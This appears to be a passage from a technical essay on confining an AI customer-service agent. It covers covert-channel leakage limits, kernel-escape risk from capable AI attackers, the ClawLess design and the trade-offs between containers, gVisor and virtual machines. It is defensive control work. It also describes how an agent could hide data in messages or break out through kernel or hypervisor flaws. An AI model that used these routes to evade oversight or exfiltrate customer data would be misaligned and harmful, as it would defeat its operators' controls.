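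Limits on data are harder to state than limits on money. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how someone could use a program without letting it pass their data to its owner. Even if the program can't access files or other programs, it may have to send its owner a bill, and the amount can carry information. It can also leak data through what Lampson called covert channels, which are things nobody meant as messages, such as how heavily the program uses the computer.

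The retailer can't remove every such channel, because the agent has to communicate to be useful. But it can limit how much each one carries. If the agent can choose between *N* different allowed messages, one message carries at most

log₂ *N* bits

Suppose a tool lets the agent add a note to a courier request. A free-text note of 200 characters, with 95 options for each character, can carry about 1,314 bits, more than enough for a 16-digit card number, which needs about 53. If the agent instead has to choose one of five fixed reasons, each request carries at most about 2.3 bits through that field. A limit on the number of requests then limits the total the agent can send through the field.

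The risk also depends on who receives the message. Refund amounts go to the retailer's own payment service, so an outsider would gain little from information hidden in them. Replies to customers and requests to the model provider do reach outsiders and have to contain free text, so the best protection for these is to limit the data available to the agent. The gateway gives the agent only the records of the customer in the token, and a fresh harness for each conversation keeps one customer's data out of the next customer's replies.

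Lampson's remedy for covert channels was to let someone other than the program decide what goes into them, for example by making the program run at a fixed speed. This wastes computing time, which the retailer's order data hardly justifies. Errico also lists logs and error messages as places where data can leak, and claims only partial protection against such leaks. Data too sensitive to risk leaking, such as full card numbers, should never reach the agent.

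### Can operators still rely on the kernel?

The second condition assumes that scripts in the retailer's pod cannot interfere with the connection check, which runs in the same kernel the scripts use. A serious flaw in that kernel could let a hostile script do so. This assumption has become harder to defend because AI models have become much better at finding flaws.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network. The network's design had passed a security review, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

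The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, the network had no defenders, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test also involved a whole network, so it doesn't show how often a model could break out of a pod. It does show that operators can no longer assume an agent lacks the skill to attack well-designed systems.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested a related model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any "Elite" challenges.

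Defenders use the same abilities. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Many will have been minor or in parts of the kernel that the retailer doesn't use. But each fix protects only the machines that install it, and attackers can learn from it where the flaw was. The NCSC writes in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

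#### Assuming a capable, hostile agent

In *ClawLess*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) design a control for the worst case, assuming that agents can carry out sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism and "will eventually be lured to become malicious". The second assumption is deliberately pessimistic but sensible for an agent that reads strangers' messages all day.

Taken literally, the first assumption would defeat ClawLess too, since "any" mechanism includes its own. Lu and colleagues avoid this by also assuming that the software and hardware they rely on have no flaws, though they admit that no such software or hardware exists. They exclude attacks that only make the system unavailable and attacks on the processor's design. Their guarantee is therefore also conditional, but in practice they can reduce the amount of software that has to be correct.

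They compare four kinds of isolation:

| Isolation | Kernel that the agent's programs use | Security | Ease of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard container, such as Docker | The host's | Low | High |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | A substitute that runs as an ordinary program | High | High |
| Virtual machine, such as Kata Containers | Its own | High | Low |
| Confidential container | Its own, in memory that the hardware protects even from the host | Highest | Low |

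Lu and colleagues count 37 published vulnerabilities for Docker in ten years, five of them rated above 9 out of 10 for severity, and only one for gVisor. The comparison unfairly favors gVisor, which Google released only in 2018 and which has far fewer users. There is still good reason to prefer gVisor, because the agent's programs make most of their requests to its user-space kernel instead of the host's kernel. ClawLess itself combines a user-space kernel with eBPF checks on system calls, but the paper reports no tests of this design.

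#### A separate kernel

If the agent runs in a virtual machine, an attacker who takes over the agent's kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that separates the virtual machine from its host. Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp in its products have been dependable, but that the proxy it wrote itself failed. Well-tested isolation is therefore a better choice than a new design, and the retailer's reviewers should spend most of their time on the parts the retailer wrote.

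The connection check has to move when the retailer adds this layer. A virtual machine handles connect() in its own kernel, so an eBPF program at the host's connect hook never runs for those calls. The same usually applies to gVisor, which has its own network code. The retailer can instead use one of the host's packet hooks to check packets as they leave the virtual machine. Two of Claude Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms work outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still hold if the agent took full control of the virtual machine.

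Virtual machines have drawbacks too. Companies that used Claude Cowork found that their security software could no longer inspect what the agent was doing, so Anthropic added logs that administrators can export. Folders shared with the host are another weak point. According to the blog post about Fronteira, NVIDIA's documentation for OpenShell warns that a compromised virtual machine may be able to reach host files outside the shared folder. The retailer should share only what the agent needs and run the virtual machine under an account with few rights.

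#### Fewer privileges and faster patches

Linux offers more than 300 system calls, and a script that adds up returned items needs only a few dozen. A seccomp filter can block the rest, so the script can't exploit flaws in kernel code that only those calls reach. The pod should also run without administrator rights.

Prompt patching matters more when attackers can study each fix quickly. If the retailer updates its machines once a month, it installs a new fix an average of 15 days after release, compared with three and a half days if it updates weekly. Kubernetes can move the pods to other machines during an update, so customers need not notice.

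#### A second boundary off the host

The strongest protection against a flaw in the host's kernel is a check that doesn't run on that host. The retailer can put the same short list of destinations into a firewall elsewhere on its network. If the kernel check and the firewall each had a 1% chance of failing in a year, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.01%. A single flaw could defeat two checks on the same kernel, so adding the second might hardly reduce the 1%.

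The tool gateway should run on separate machines from the agent for the same reason. Both run in the same cluster, and Kubernetes might place them on one machine unless the retailer forbids it. An attacker who controlled that machine could take the gateway's credential for the payment service and use it without following the gateway's rules.

If the gateway and the firewall ran outside the agent's machine, an attacker who took over that machine would get the customer tokens in use there and could read those customers' orders until the tokens expired. The attacker could also request refunds, but the gateway would still refuse any of $500 or more, and the payment service would cap the day's refunds at $8,000.
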